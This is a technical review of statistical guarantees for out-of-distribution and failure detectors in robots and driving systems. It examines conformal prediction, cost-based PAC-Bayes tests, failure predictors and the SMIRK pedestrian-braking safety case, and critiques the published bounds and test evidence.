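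They trained a variational autoencoder on 1,600 images from a driving simulator, all from one stretch of road in dry, bright conditions. The autoencoder reduces each image to 16 numbers. They used 200 of the images to define a "safe" region, where the encodings of normal images lie close together, and the detector treats anything outside it as OOD. The cut-off depends on β = 0.0275, the share of normal images that the region may leave out.

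To verify the detector, they drew N random points from the autoencoder's own distribution of normal images and counted the r points that fell outside the region. Their bound is

ε = [r(1 − β) + L + √(L² + 2r(1 − β)L)] / N, where L = ln(1/δ)

In one trial with N = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, 436 points fell outside, and the published bound was 5.6%. Every point in the sample represents a normal image, so the count measures false alarms. Prashant and Easwaran instead interpret the bound as a limit on how often the detector mistakes OOD images for normal ones.

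For example, a detector that accepts every image misses every OOD input, yet it would get the best possible bound. None of the 10,000 points would fall outside its region, so r = 0 and the formula gives 0.28%. A detector that rejects every image misses no OOD inputs, but its bound would be close to 100%.

Prashant and Easwaran explain that they sampled normal points because learning the distribution of OOD images is infeasible. They are right about the obstacle, but sampling normal images does not get around it. The bound is also slightly wrong for false alarms, because the factor 1 − β makes it too small. In their trial with a million points, 4.32% fell outside the region, while the formula gives 4.31%.

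### Guaranteeing detection with examples of danger

Conformal prediction can guarantee a detection rate if the calibration set consists of the events to be detected. Suppose an engineer has 25 recorded faults and sets the threshold just low enough to flag all of them. If a 26th fault is exchangeable with these, it has at most a 1 in 26 chance (about 3.8%) of scoring below all the others and being missed. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses 25 unsafe flights of a simulated quadcopter in this way.

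Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to warnings for drivers and to a robot that grasps objects in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. They note that a system could meet the guarantee by always warning, so they also measured the false alarm rate, which stayed below 1% in many of their tests.

Luo and colleagues' guarantee applies to each dangerous event separately, so misses may still occur together. They consider this acceptable for a driver who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. A lens design that smears in rain, for example, may cause misses in many cars on the same evening.

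Like a detection rate measured on wild data, the guarantee covers only dangers similar to those recorded.

### Why steps of one run are not exchangeable

A guarantee on false alarms is difficult to establish when a detector monitors an agent, because the agent's steps are not exchangeable. A lunar lander, for example, starts high, descends and touches down, and shuffling those steps would produce an impossible flight. One result is the drift in detector scores described earlier. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of fault-free runs as faulty, eight of their fifteen detectors appeared to detect faults.

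Prashant and colleagues calibrate on M steps, each starting where the last one ended. If these steps come from two flights of 500 steps each, the calibration set has 1,000 entries but only two independent flights. A false alarm rate of 5% per step could then mean scattered alarms in every flight, or continuous alarms in one flight out of twenty.

Dependence between steps does not always weaken the guarantee this much. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) explain why ordinary conformal prediction often still works on such data. They measure how much the distribution of a series changes when two blocks swap places and the values in a gap between them are left out. If each value depends mainly on the last t values, the resulting error in the guarantee is roughly proportional to t/n. For t = 20 and n = 2,000, that is on the order of 1%, compared with 10% under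 an earlier bound proportional to √(t/n).

This result is useful for a process that behaves the same way over time, such as a cold store in steady operation. A landing is not such a process, because its start and end differ systematically. *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The error becomes negligible only if the calibration set is much longer than the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state.

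### Using whole runs or windows

The simplest remedy is to treat each run as one data point. An engineer could record 99 clean runs, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the fifth highest of these 99 values. If a new clean run is exchangeable with the others, the chance that it raises any alarm is at most 5%, however strongly its steps depend on one another. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates a robot monitor on full runs for this reason. The drawback is that there is much less calibration data, because 99 runs of 500 steps yield 99 values instead of 49,500.

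A single threshold for the whole run can also be too high for phases in which scores are normally low. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which studies robots controlled by models that combine vision and language, sets a separate threshold for each step by adding a margin to the average score of successful runs at that step.

An overlapping team built two detectors, first for single inputs and then for sequences. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) transforms an image, for example by rotating it, and tests how predictably a network responds. It adds up the errors over several random transformations and converts the total into one p-value. The false alarm guarantee applies to single, independent inputs and does not extend to video.

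*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) examines windows of 16 successive frames. It plays a window at double speed, backwards or in shuffled order, and a network has to identify the change. If a camera has frozen, each frame looks normal, but the network can't distinguish forwards from backwards. On simulated drives, the detector's AUROC was 0.997 for fog and 0.989 for darkness.

CODiT takes one random window from each recorded drive to make the calibration data independent. With 13 calibration drives, the lowest possible p-value is 1/14, or about 7%, so no single p-value could meet a 5% limit. CODiT therefore calculates 20 p-values, each with a new random transformation and newly chosen calibration windows. It combines them with Fisher's method, in which many fairly low p-values together count as strong evidence.

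Fisher's method requires independent p-values, and the proof assumes that the 20 p-values are independent. But they all come from the same window, and a normal window that is hard to read could score badly under every transformation. In the extreme case where all 20 were always equal, a nominal 5% limit would flag about 21% of normal windows. Kaur and colleagues found that the average false alarm rate matched the limit in practice, but their test combined only five p-values and used about 862 overlapping calibration windows, whereas the proof requires one window per drive.

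Their theorem also covers only one window. They state that a guarantee for a sequence would need a fresh calibration set for every input, which is impractical, so they reuse one. Combining successive windows by Fisher's method would then be unreliable, because p-values from a shared calibration set are correlated, as Bates and colleagues proved. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, the chance of a false alarm for the whole batch rises from a nominal 5% to about 20%.

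An extension, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024), uses other rules to combine the results from successive windows. One of them, the Bonferroni method, is valid however the windows depend on one another. It divides the limit by the number of windows, so brief faults are harder to detect in longer runs. In a run of 100 windows, at least one window's p-value has to fall to 0.05% to raise an alarm.

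### Betting against normality

A newer group of methods accumulates evidence over time. A conformal test martingale works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the next p-value will be low. Suppose the money grows by half after a p-value below 0.5 and shrinks by half after a higher one, and an alarm is raised at 20 units, which eight low p-values in a row are enough to reach. If the data are exchangeable, the game is fair, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the detector is used.

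*Betting on Moments* (2026) uses bets that also respond when the spread of the p-values changes. *WATCH* (2025) is designed to adapt to mild shifts and raise alarms only for severe ones, which helps availability but requires the developer to decide which shifts are mild.

Standard martingales rank each score among all earlier ones, including those from after a shift. As post-shift scores accumulate, new ones look less unusual and the evidence of a shift weakens. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) builds on a remedy that compares every score with a fixed reference set and deducts a penalty for the set's limited size. It also addresses late shifts, which the earlier way of choosing bets handled poorly.

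A martingale that receives every step of a landing would detect the landing itself, because ordinary descent breaks exchangeability. For a delivery vehicle that makes similar trips, the developer could instead supply one p-value per trip. With the bets above, an alarm would take at least eight trips. That may be soon enough to catch tyres that wear down over weeks, but not a wheel that sticks halfway through a trip.

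## A guarantee built on the cost of failure

The detectors described so far look for unusual readings or transitions. *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and Majumdar, 2022) instead measures how well a robot does its task. Training certifies a limit on the robot's expected cost, and the detector raises an alarm if the cost in new environments exceeds that limit by more than chance can explain.

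An environment here means everything outside the robot during one run, such as a layout of obstacles or the shape and position of a mug. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 is worst. Farid and colleagues call new environments OOD only if the policy's expected cost in them is higher than in training, so an obstacle course that looks completely different but is no harder does not count.

### The bound from training

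The limit comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. The developer first chooses a probability distribution P₀ over policies, for instance a bell curve for each weight of a neural network. Training on m environments shifts this to a new distribution P, and the developer draws one policy π from P to put into service. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected cost in the training distribution is at most

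C_S(π) + √R, where R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / (2m)

- C_S(π) is the policy's average cost in the m training environments.
- D₂(P‖P₀), the Rényi divergence, measures how far training moved the distribution. It is zero if P equals P₀, and it grows as training fits the policies more closely to the data.
- δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong because the training environments, or the policy drawn, happened to be unrepresentative.
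- m is the number of training environments, which must be independent draws. More of them shrink the margin √R.

With δ = 1%, the margin is at least 0.033 for 10,000 environments and 0.14 for 500. The grasping experiment used 500 mugs, yet its published bound is 0.10, below that minimum. An extended version of the paper, *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021), contains a tighter inequality partway through the proof. That inequality would allow 0.10 if the policy failed on fewer than about 3% of the training mugs, so the published bound may come from it.

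Most earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for robots cover the average over all the policies in P, so checking one would require trying many policies in every new environment. This bound applies to the single deployed policy.

### Ten new environments

Suppose training certifies that a delivery vehicle's expected cost is at most 0.2, with δ = 1%. In ten new environments, its cost averages 0.6. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent costs between 0 and 1 can exceed its expected value by luck. The chance of an excess of at least τ is at most

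exp(−2nτ²)

Here n = 10 and τ = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which gives exp(−3.2), or about 4%. If the new environments are no worse than the old ones, an average this high has at most about a 4% chance of occurring.

That calculation assumes the limit of 0.2 is correct, and there is up to a 1% chance that it isn't. The overall chance of such a false alarm is therefore at most about 5%. Each new batch of environments brings a new 4% chance of a false alarm, but a wrong limit stays wrong for every batch. None of these percentages is the probability that nothing has changed, which also depends on how often environments change.

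Farid and colleagues offer two versions of the test. One compares the 4% with a chosen level, such as 5%, and would raise an alarm here. The other, which includes δ in its false alarm limit, subtracts a further margin √(ln(1/δ′)/2n) from the average cost and raises an alarm only if the result exceeds the bound. With δ = 1% and δ′ = 4%, that margin is 0.401, so an average cost of 0.6 falls just short of raising an alarm.

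Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds for every possible distribution of costs. If each run either passes or fails, with a 20% chance of failure, the probability of six or more failures in ten runs is only 0.6%. An exact test for pass-or-fail costs would therefore need fewer failures to raise an alarm.

### What the cost has to measure

The proof requires the cost to lie between fixed limits. A total reward with a known minimum and maximum qualifies because the developer can rescale it, but an unlimited penalty does not. The robot must also be able to measure the cost after each run in service, which rules out a reward that only a simulator can calculate. A drone, for example, can record the shortest distance its depth sensor measures during the run. The sensor in the experiments covers 120 degrees, so an obstacle that stays outside its view does not affect the cost.

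The new environments must be independent draws too. Like conformal tests on whole runs, the guarantee allows dependence between the steps of a run, but not between runs. Suppose it rains one evening in ten, and the vehicle's cost averages 0.1 in dry weather and 0.7 in rain. Its expected cost is 0.16, within the limit of 0.2. Ten trips on a wet evening would average about 0.7. The formula gives a chance below 1% for an average that high, but it happens one evening in ten, even though the distribution of weather is the same as in training.

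No theorem establishes that the cost reflects harm. In the first grasping experiment, a run had zero cost if the arm lifted the mug 10 cm without the palm of the gripper touching it. A later experiment from the same laboratory also counts a run as failed if the gripper pushes on the mug with more than 20 newtons before grasping it, for example when a finger strikes the rim. Suppose new mugs raise the share of runs with such a push from 1% to 30%, while the arm lifts as many mugs as before. The cost as defined in the first experiment would not change, and the guarantee on false alarms would still hold, but it would not address the risk of broken mugs.

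Averaging can hide a hazard even when the cost includes it. The drone's cost in the original experiments is

max(0, 1 − d/30)

where d is its smallest distance from an obstacle in centimetres. A pass at 15 cm costs 0.5 and a collision costs 1. If the drone used to pass at 15 cm on every flight, and now crashes on four flights in ten and stays well clear on the rest, its expected cost falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The detector would treat this as an improvement. A developer who cares mainly about crashes should give them a separate cost and a separate test.

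### Mugs, bowls and a drone

The simulated training mugs stood within a square 10 cm across. Farid and colleagues widened the square in steps and tested the arm on sets of ten mugs. The detectors reported OOD conditions once the square reached 40 cm in simulation and 50 cm on a real arm. When bowls replaced mugs, the detectors needed four attempts in simulation and three on the real arm. These low counts come from checking the result after every attempt, but the guarantee is for a number of runs fixed in advance. Each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm, and Farid and colleagues leave a guarantee for continuous checking to future work.

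For the drone, training on 10,000 simulated obstacle courses gave a bound of 0.222, again with δ = 1%. A separate 10,000 courses were used to choose P₀, which must not depend on the data used to compute the bound. Farid and colleagues compared their detectors with two that use only the policy network's outputs. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) flags an input when the network's highest probability is low, and MaxLogit flags it when the largest raw output is low.

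The detectors differed most clearly on courses with four randomly placed obstacles instead of nine, where the expected cost was 0.02 lower than in training. The baselines, MSP and MaxLogit, flagged 95.7% and 50.9% of the ten-course test sets, while the cost-based detectors flagged 0.1%. The baselines correctly detected a change, but stopping the drone there would have gained nothing. They also exceeded their intended 5% false alarm rate on new courses from the training distribution. On moderately harder courses, though, the baselines raised alarms more often than the cost-based detectors did.

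In tests on a real drone, that caution kept both versions from raising an alarm over ten flights through narrower gaps. The published statistics correspond to an average cost of about 0.51, more than twice the bound, but an alarm after ten flights requires an average above about 0.61. Wind from a fan did trigger the detectors at its full strength of about 5 metres per second. Wind doesn't appear in the depth image that the policy receives, so MSP and MaxLogit could not have detected it directly.

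### False alarms and misses

The original paper's guarantee limits only false alarms. If the cost in new environments is no higher than in the training ones, the second version of the test raises an alarm with probability at most δ + δ′, or 5% in these experiments. Farid and colleagues call a limit on misses an open question.

The extended version claims a limit on "false negatives", but it defines the term unusually. Its detector can output OOD, within-distribution or unknown, and a false negative occurs only when it labels costlier environments within-distribution. A detector that always output "unknown" would therefore have no false negatives. The limit doesn't cover how often costlier environments go without an alarm, which a safety case needs.

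The detector also usually returns "unknown" for a good policy. To return "within-distribution", it must establish that the new cost is no higher than a lower bound on the training cost. If that lower bound is 0.1, this takes at least 161 runs, all with zero cost, using the same 1% and 4% as before.

The same inequality can limit ordinary misses if the developer states how large an increase in cost matters. Suppose the certified limit is 0.2. A 95% chance of an alarm when the expected cost rises to 0.4 requires about 156 runs. If each run either passes or fails, about 62 will fail before the test is complete.

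### The evidence arrives after the harm

The detector uses the accidents themselves as evidence, which may be acceptable when they are 62 dropped mugs but not when they are 62 collisions. The robot arm experiment showed that even an alarm raised before an accident can come too late. Farid and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest basing a future detector on predicted costs.

A suitable cost can reduce the harm. The drone's cost starts to rise 30 cm from an obstacle, so near misses can trigger an alarm before any crash. The developer can also run the test before deployment, and Hodge and colleagues list this method for both verification and operation. Failures on a closed track need not injure anyone, but the track must resemble the conditions in service.

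In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) take the more direct approach of training a second network to predict during a run whether the policy will fail. On the drone, this network receives the four latest depth images, updated 20 times a second, and the drone stops and lands if the network predicts a failure. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the share of runs with a wrong prediction.

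| | Random obstacles | Hidden obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated flights that crash without the predictor | 25.3% | 51.4% |
| Guaranteed limit on wrong predictions | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Wrong predictions in simulation | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Wrong predictions in 15 real flights | 1 | 2 |

All three errors in the real flights were needless stops. The predictor warned in all 11 flights that would have crashed, though a sample this small is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 24%.

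A limit on total errors can still allow many misses. With random obstacles, a predictor that missed half of all crashes and never raised a false alarm would stay within the 12.8% limit. Farid and colleagues therefore derive separate bounds on the false alarm and miss rates, and let the developer choose how heavily training penalises each type of error. In simulation, these bounds were close to the measured rates. The bounds hold with high probability over training sets, whereas an ordinary conformal bound holds only on average.

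The guarantee counts a warning as correct if it comes at any step before the failure. The real drone takes about half a second to stop, so it would still crash after a warning one step before impact, but that warning would count as correct. A developer could fix this by recording each failure as starting half a second earlier.

### What the prediction guarantee gives up

The predictor can limit missed failures because it learned from thousands of simulated crashes, but the bounds assume that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones. They cover the predictor's early warnings of familiar kinds of failure and don't apply in OOD conditions. Farid and colleagues leave extending the bounds to such conditions for future work.

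The limitation applies even when a system moves from a simulator to a real machine. In 30 attempts to grasp real mugs, four predictions were wrong, including one missed failure. That error rate of 13.3% is slightly above the 13.0% bound calculated in simulation. Thirty attempts are too few to show that the bound failed, and the theorem doesn't cover the real arm anyway.

Rare failures are another difficulty. At a crash rate of 25.3%, 10,000 simulated flights produce about 2,530 crashes. A policy that crashed once in a thousand flights would need about 2.5 million flights to produce as many. The policies in these experiments failed in roughly 12% to 51% of runs, and Farid and colleagues say that meaningful guarantees for much safer policies may need far more data.

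The predictor could stop dangerous runs while the cost-based test checks whether conditions have become worse since training. However, when the predictor stops a run, the test loses evidence of whether that run would have failed. After the predictor stopped a real drone, the researchers flew the course again without the predictor to see whether the drone would have crashed. Nobody would repeat a dangerous trip with passengers to find out, so the test would need a cost it can still measure after a stop.

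### Newer failure detectors

Newer detectors mostly avoid the need for recorded failures, but they give up the bound on misses. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, present FIPER, which monitors robots that learned by imitating people. It raises an alarm only when two signs occur together over a short period:

- The robot's observations are unfamiliar. A network trained to copy the outputs of a fixed random network copies them badly for unfamiliar inputs.
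- The policy is undecided. Its randomly sampled plans scatter widely instead of gathering around a few clear choices.

Requiring both signs helps avoid false alarms from harmless novelty, which were common in the robot arm experiment. Across five tasks, FIPER detected 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. When either sign was enough to trigger an alarm, it detected every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs.

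Without data from failures, Römer and colleagues can prove a limit only on false alarms in successful in-distribution runs. Their best results use a threshold that the proof doesn't cover. With a covered threshold, FIPER detected 72% of failures, and its alarms came on average 47% of the way through the maximum run length instead of 30%.

Most of the 2026 detectors also set their thresholds from successful runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses one constant threshold per task, while *FailureSpot* (2026) varies the threshold over the run and compares alarms with when a failure begins. *FailureSpot* calibrates on familiar tasks and tests on new ones, where the usual conformal guarantee does not apply.

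*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) addresses that mismatch for robots that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It adds clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the runs used to train and calibrate the detector. With these runs, the detector separated successes from failures better in both simulated and real tests. On one real robot policy, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but always predicting failure would have scored 0.73. The added runs make calibration more like deployment, but *SAFECAST* doesn't claim that the two are exchangeable.

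*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) applies the guarantee before deployment. It treats each policy as one data point and limits the chance of approving a policy whose failure rate in a fixed set of scenarios is too high. The limit assumes that the submitted policy is exchangeable with the calibration policies, which is no longer true if a developer trains many policies and submits the best-looking one. The limit also covers only failures that can occur in the scenarios and that the failure label includes.

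## A complete safety case for a pedestrian braking system

A safety case has to connect a detector's test results to a hazard of a particular machine. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, a system that brakes a simulated car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK's OOD detector is an autoencoder, and the published counts are detailed enough to show the detector's benefits and drawbacks.

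### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK assists a human driver. It decides in five steps:

1. A radar tracks objects ahead. If the car is less than four seconds from hitting one, SMIRK takes the latest camera image.
2. A neural network, YOLOv5, looks for a pedestrian in the image and draws a box around any it finds.
3. The autoencoder checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images.
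4. A few simple rules reject absurd detections, such as flying pedestrians.
5. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes at full power.

The autoencoder receives only detections that YOLOv5 has classified as pedestrians. It can only cancel braking, so it can prevent false braking but can't make the system brake for a pedestrian that YOLOv5 missed.

SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow. It covers single-lane country roads in clear daytime weather, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

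Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, such as a traffic cone. They call the second hazard ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake but can't counteract ghost braking. The most obvious danger of ghost braking is a collision from behind, which SMIRK's tests can't measure because the ODD contains no other cars.

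### From reconstruction error to a rejected detection

The autoencoder compresses the contents of the box to 1,024 numbers, about 3% of the original size, and rebuilds the image from them. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, and it should be larger for unfamiliar objects. If the error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as OOD and doesn't brake. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that threshold corresponds to a typical error of about 0.06 per pixel.

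SMIRK departs slightly from training on clean ID data alone, because 0.23% of its development images contained cylinders. The developers also used cylinders to set the threshold, choosing a value that rejected roughly as many validation images as there were outliers in the validation set. The threshold is therefore not based on a target false alarm rate.

Three other design choices affect the safety argument:

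- **The input.** The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole image. It showed promise in detecting nightfall and fog, but a small object barely changed the error. They switched to the contents of the box, so the final detector is a weaker check on whether the car has left its ODD.
- **The range.** The autoencoder couldn't reliably separate cylinders from pedestrians close to the car, so SMIRK ignores it within 10 metres. At closing speeds above 2.5 metres per second, an object on a steady collision course triggers the radar before that point. The gap therefore matters mainly for objects that appear late.
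- **The memory.** Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show. One bad image of a pedestrian can therefore prevent braking altogether.

### One requirement from hazard to argument

Hawkins and colleagues designed AMLAS, York's method for assuring machine learning components, in six stages. Each stage after the first covers one part of the component's development or use. Every stage ends with a written argument, and a failure at one stage can send the developers back to an earlier one. SMIRK's safety case contains 34 documents, and the table follows the ghost braking hazard through them.

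| AMLAS stage | What SMIRK's developers did about ghost braking |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Required braking "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and made the pedestrian recognition component responsible |
| 2. Requirements | Required the component to reject false detections unlike the training data, and allowed false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres |
| 3. Data | Required non-pedestrian objects "of a type that may appear in the ODD", and chose five shapes |
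| 4. Learning | Trained both networks with cylinders as the only such shape, set the thresholds, and tested with cones and spheres |
| 5. Verification | Had engineers from another company test with cubes and pyramids |
| 6. Deployment | Ran the whole system in simulated scenarios and logged its known errors |

The argument is easy to follow, so its weaknesses are easy to see. The hazard covers every object that isn't a pedestrian, but the stage 2 requirement covers only those that look unfamiliar. A shop mannequin might resemble the training images closely enough to get past the detector. The 0.1% limit came from earlier research on such detectors, whereas Pai's limit for runway signs was derived from a tolerable rate of failed alerts. The data requirement also conflicts with the ODD, which allows no objects except a pedestrian.

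Borg and colleagues draw each argument as a diagram in which claims branch into narrower claims and end in evidence. The branch on missed pedestrians leads to detailed requirements and then to test results. The branch on unfamiliar objects ends in the design of the "safety cage", which contains the autoencoder and the rules. The design shows that the system has a detector, but measurements are needed to show that the detector works. Those appear in the stage 5 argument, under a general claim that the component meets all its requirements.

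### What the autoencoder rejected

The developers set YOLOv5's confidence threshold so that it made false detections in 0.1% of the validation images, where the only other shape was the cylinder. Within 80 metres, the false detection rate was 0.42% in the test with cones and spheres and 0.21% in the test with cubes and pyramids. Without the autoencoder, SMIRK would have failed the requirement in both tests.

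These percentages look small because more than 99% of the images came from scenarios with pedestrians. Only about 1,000 images in each test came from scenarios with shapes, and YOLOv5 made 688 false detections in the first test and 456 in the second. The autoencoder rejected all of them. The next table, calculated from the published counts at all distances, compares these rejections with those of real pedestrians.

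| Object | YOLOv5 detections | Rejected by the autoencoder | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones and spheres | 688 | 688 | 100% |
| Cubes and pyramids | 456 | 456 | 100% |
| Man, business casual clothes | 67,470 | 10 | 0.01% |
| Woman, casual clothes | 67,479 | 11 | 0.02% |
| Woman, business clothes | 67,495 | 13 | 0.02% |
| Child | 63,408 | 203 | 0.3% |
| Male road worker | 67,555 | 2,546 | 3.8% |

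The road worker's result stands out, probably because the training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and nobody in work clothes. Like the rare road sign, the worker is inside the ODD but apparently OOD for the autoencoder. The developers' own test included only the first two pedestrians in the table and showed no sign of the problem.

Every pedestrian that the autoencoder wrongly rejected in the independent test was within 50 metres of the car. The table below shows how this affected three requirements in that test.

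| Measure | Limit | YOLOv5 alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Sequences of five images with at least two misses, within 80 metres | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to have more than one miss, but they compare the measurement with a limit of 3%. Under the 1% limit, the autoencoder introduced a new violation when it fixed the earlier one.

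The 7% limit also masks a higher miss rate for the road worker. Each pedestrian went through the same 616 scenarios, so the road worker must appear in about 29,000 of the images within 50 metres. With 2,546 rejections, SMIRK missed the worker in nearly 9% of those images. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for children, whom they call the "most troublesome slice of data", but not for the road worker, who is also absent from the log of known errors.

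Whether the autoencoder makes the car safer depends on how often the car encounters pedestrians and other objects on a collision course, and the safety case contains no estimate of either frequency. The safety case includes an argument that a wrong rejection is tolerable because the human driver remains in control, but this argument would not apply to a driverless car.

### Tests of the whole system

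For the system tests, Borg and colleagues varied features such as the pedestrian's appearance, distance and speed. Testing every combination would have taken 2,430 runs with pedestrians and 324 with shapes. They instead selected 25 pedestrian scenarios and 13 shape scenarios in which every pair of settings occurs at least once, then repeated all 38 with the numerical settings randomly changed by up to 10%.

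SMIRK braked for the pedestrian in every run and never braked for a shape. In the 25 original scenarios, it avoided all but two collisions. In one collision, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting them. Both runs counted as passes because the test required only that SMIRK begin to brake.

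In the second collision, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared from the start would have slowed to about 3 metres per second before reaching the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK braked as soon as the radar raised its alert, so the radar or the brakes may have reacted late.

These tests were too few to reveal the problem with the road worker, who appeared in eight runs, including the altered copies. If SMIRK had a 9% chance of ignoring the worker in each run, there would still be a 47% chance that all eight succeeded. The tests also don't show how much the autoencoder contributed, because Borg and colleagues report no runs with it switched off.

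### Claims that depend on the simulator and the ODD

The evidence against ghost braking comes from four smooth geometric shapes that happened to be in the simulator's catalogue. Each crossed the road in 20 scripted runs for the image tests. Even if those 80 runs were a random sample of real objects, zero failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.7%. The developers chose the pedestrians more carefully, comparing their mix with Swedish accident statistics, but they had no similar data on the objects that cars mistake for people.

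The simulated world contains only scripted objects, and its scenery barely changes apart from the moving clouds. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this particularly limits the examples of things that aren't pedestrians. On a real road, the autoencoder would have to reconstruct pedestrians against hedges, shadows and parked cars, so its false alarm rate could be much higher. The radar tests are simplified too, with one radar signature for all pedestrians and another for all shapes.

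The rule that a rejected object stays rejected works only because each scene contains a single object. With two pedestrians, SMIRK would need to keep track of which one it had rejected, and confusing them could make it ignore the one it had not rejected.

### Why an autoencoder can rebuild unfamiliar inputs

SMIRK's safety argument depends on unfamiliar objects producing large reconstruction errors. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that these errors can be small even for inputs arbitrarily far from the training data.

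Suppose the cold store has two temperature sensors that normally agree. A simple autoencoder compresses each pair of readings to one number, their average, and rebuilds both readings from it. If the sensors read 5 and 7 degrees, it returns 6 and 6, and the squared error of 1 reveals a fault. If a fire drives both sensors to 500 degrees, it returns 500 and 500 with no error, because it has learned how the readings relate to each other but not which temperatures are normal.

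The proof covers linear autoencoders, which can only add and scale their inputs. Most modern networks use ReLU units, which switch on or off depending on the input. Beyond the edge of the training data, the units may stop switching, and the network then behaves like a linear one. Other activation functions reduce this problem, but low errors can still occur in the gap between two groups of normal data.

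Bouman and Heskes also found the failure in image networks. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then constructed an image that resembled none of these digits. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. Such failures depended on which digits the network was trained on and on its random starting weights, and they sometimes disappeared and returned during training. A developer can't tell from normal data alone whether a particular network has the flaw.

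The researchers had searched for these images, so the experiment doesn't show how often real objects would escape detection. In SMIRK, such an object would cause ghost braking only if YOLOv5 also mistook it for a pedestrian. But both networks learned from the same images, so an object that YOLOv5 mistakes for a pedestrian may well escape detection by the other network too.

Success with cubes and pyramids is therefore weak evidence about other objects. The tests support the claim that the autoencoder rejected false detections of four shapes in one simulator, but not the claim that it meets the broader requirement to reject whatever is unlike the training data. The size of the error also doesn't measure how likely an object is to be OOD, since Mittag and colleagues warn against reading reconstruction error as a calibrated probability.

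Developers can look for the flaw before deployment by searching for out-of-distribution inputs that the network reconstructs well, as Bouman and Heskes recommend. Their network compressed each input to two numbers, so they could check a grid of values. SMIRK's network compresses each input to 1,024 numbers, so the search would require an optimisation method, and SMIRK's safety case reports no such search.

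Another option is to train with a few labelled anomalies, as in *Reconstruction Error-based Anomaly Detection with Few Outlying Examples* (2023). This method widens the gap between the reconstruction errors on normal and anomalous examples, and it outperformed a standard autoencoder. For SMIRK, the labelled anomalies would be more objects like the cylinder. The developers would have to check that the detector had not become worse at rejecting other kinds of anomaly, a problem that occurred in the experiments by Ye and colleagues.

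### Later cases and reinforcement learning agents

Later work has extended SMIRK's data more than its argument. *PCICF* (2025) adds groups of pedestrians to the images, because scenes with one person don't represent a city crossing. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites SMIRK and covers driving models that combine vision, language and action. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers AI systems more generally.

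Three published cases concern reinforcement learning agents, and in each of them reward trains the controller instead of a detector.

*Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) builds on SMIRK and AMLAS to present a safety case for the QCar, a small research vehicle that has to cross a junction with three other cars. Sivakumar explains that complete safety cases are rarely public because they take a long time to write and can reveal sensitive designs. The QCar case covers only the scoping, requirements and deployment stages, and omits data, learning and verification, which produced most of the evidence about SMIRK's autoencoder.

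In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS principles to an agent that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They defined four dangerous decisions, such as withholding treatment from a patient with low blood pressure, and retrained the agent with a penalty for each. In recorded patient data, the retrained agent chose 12% fewer dangerous decisions than the doctors had. The safety evidence concerns these known hazards, and the researchers didn't test a detector for patients unlike those in the records.

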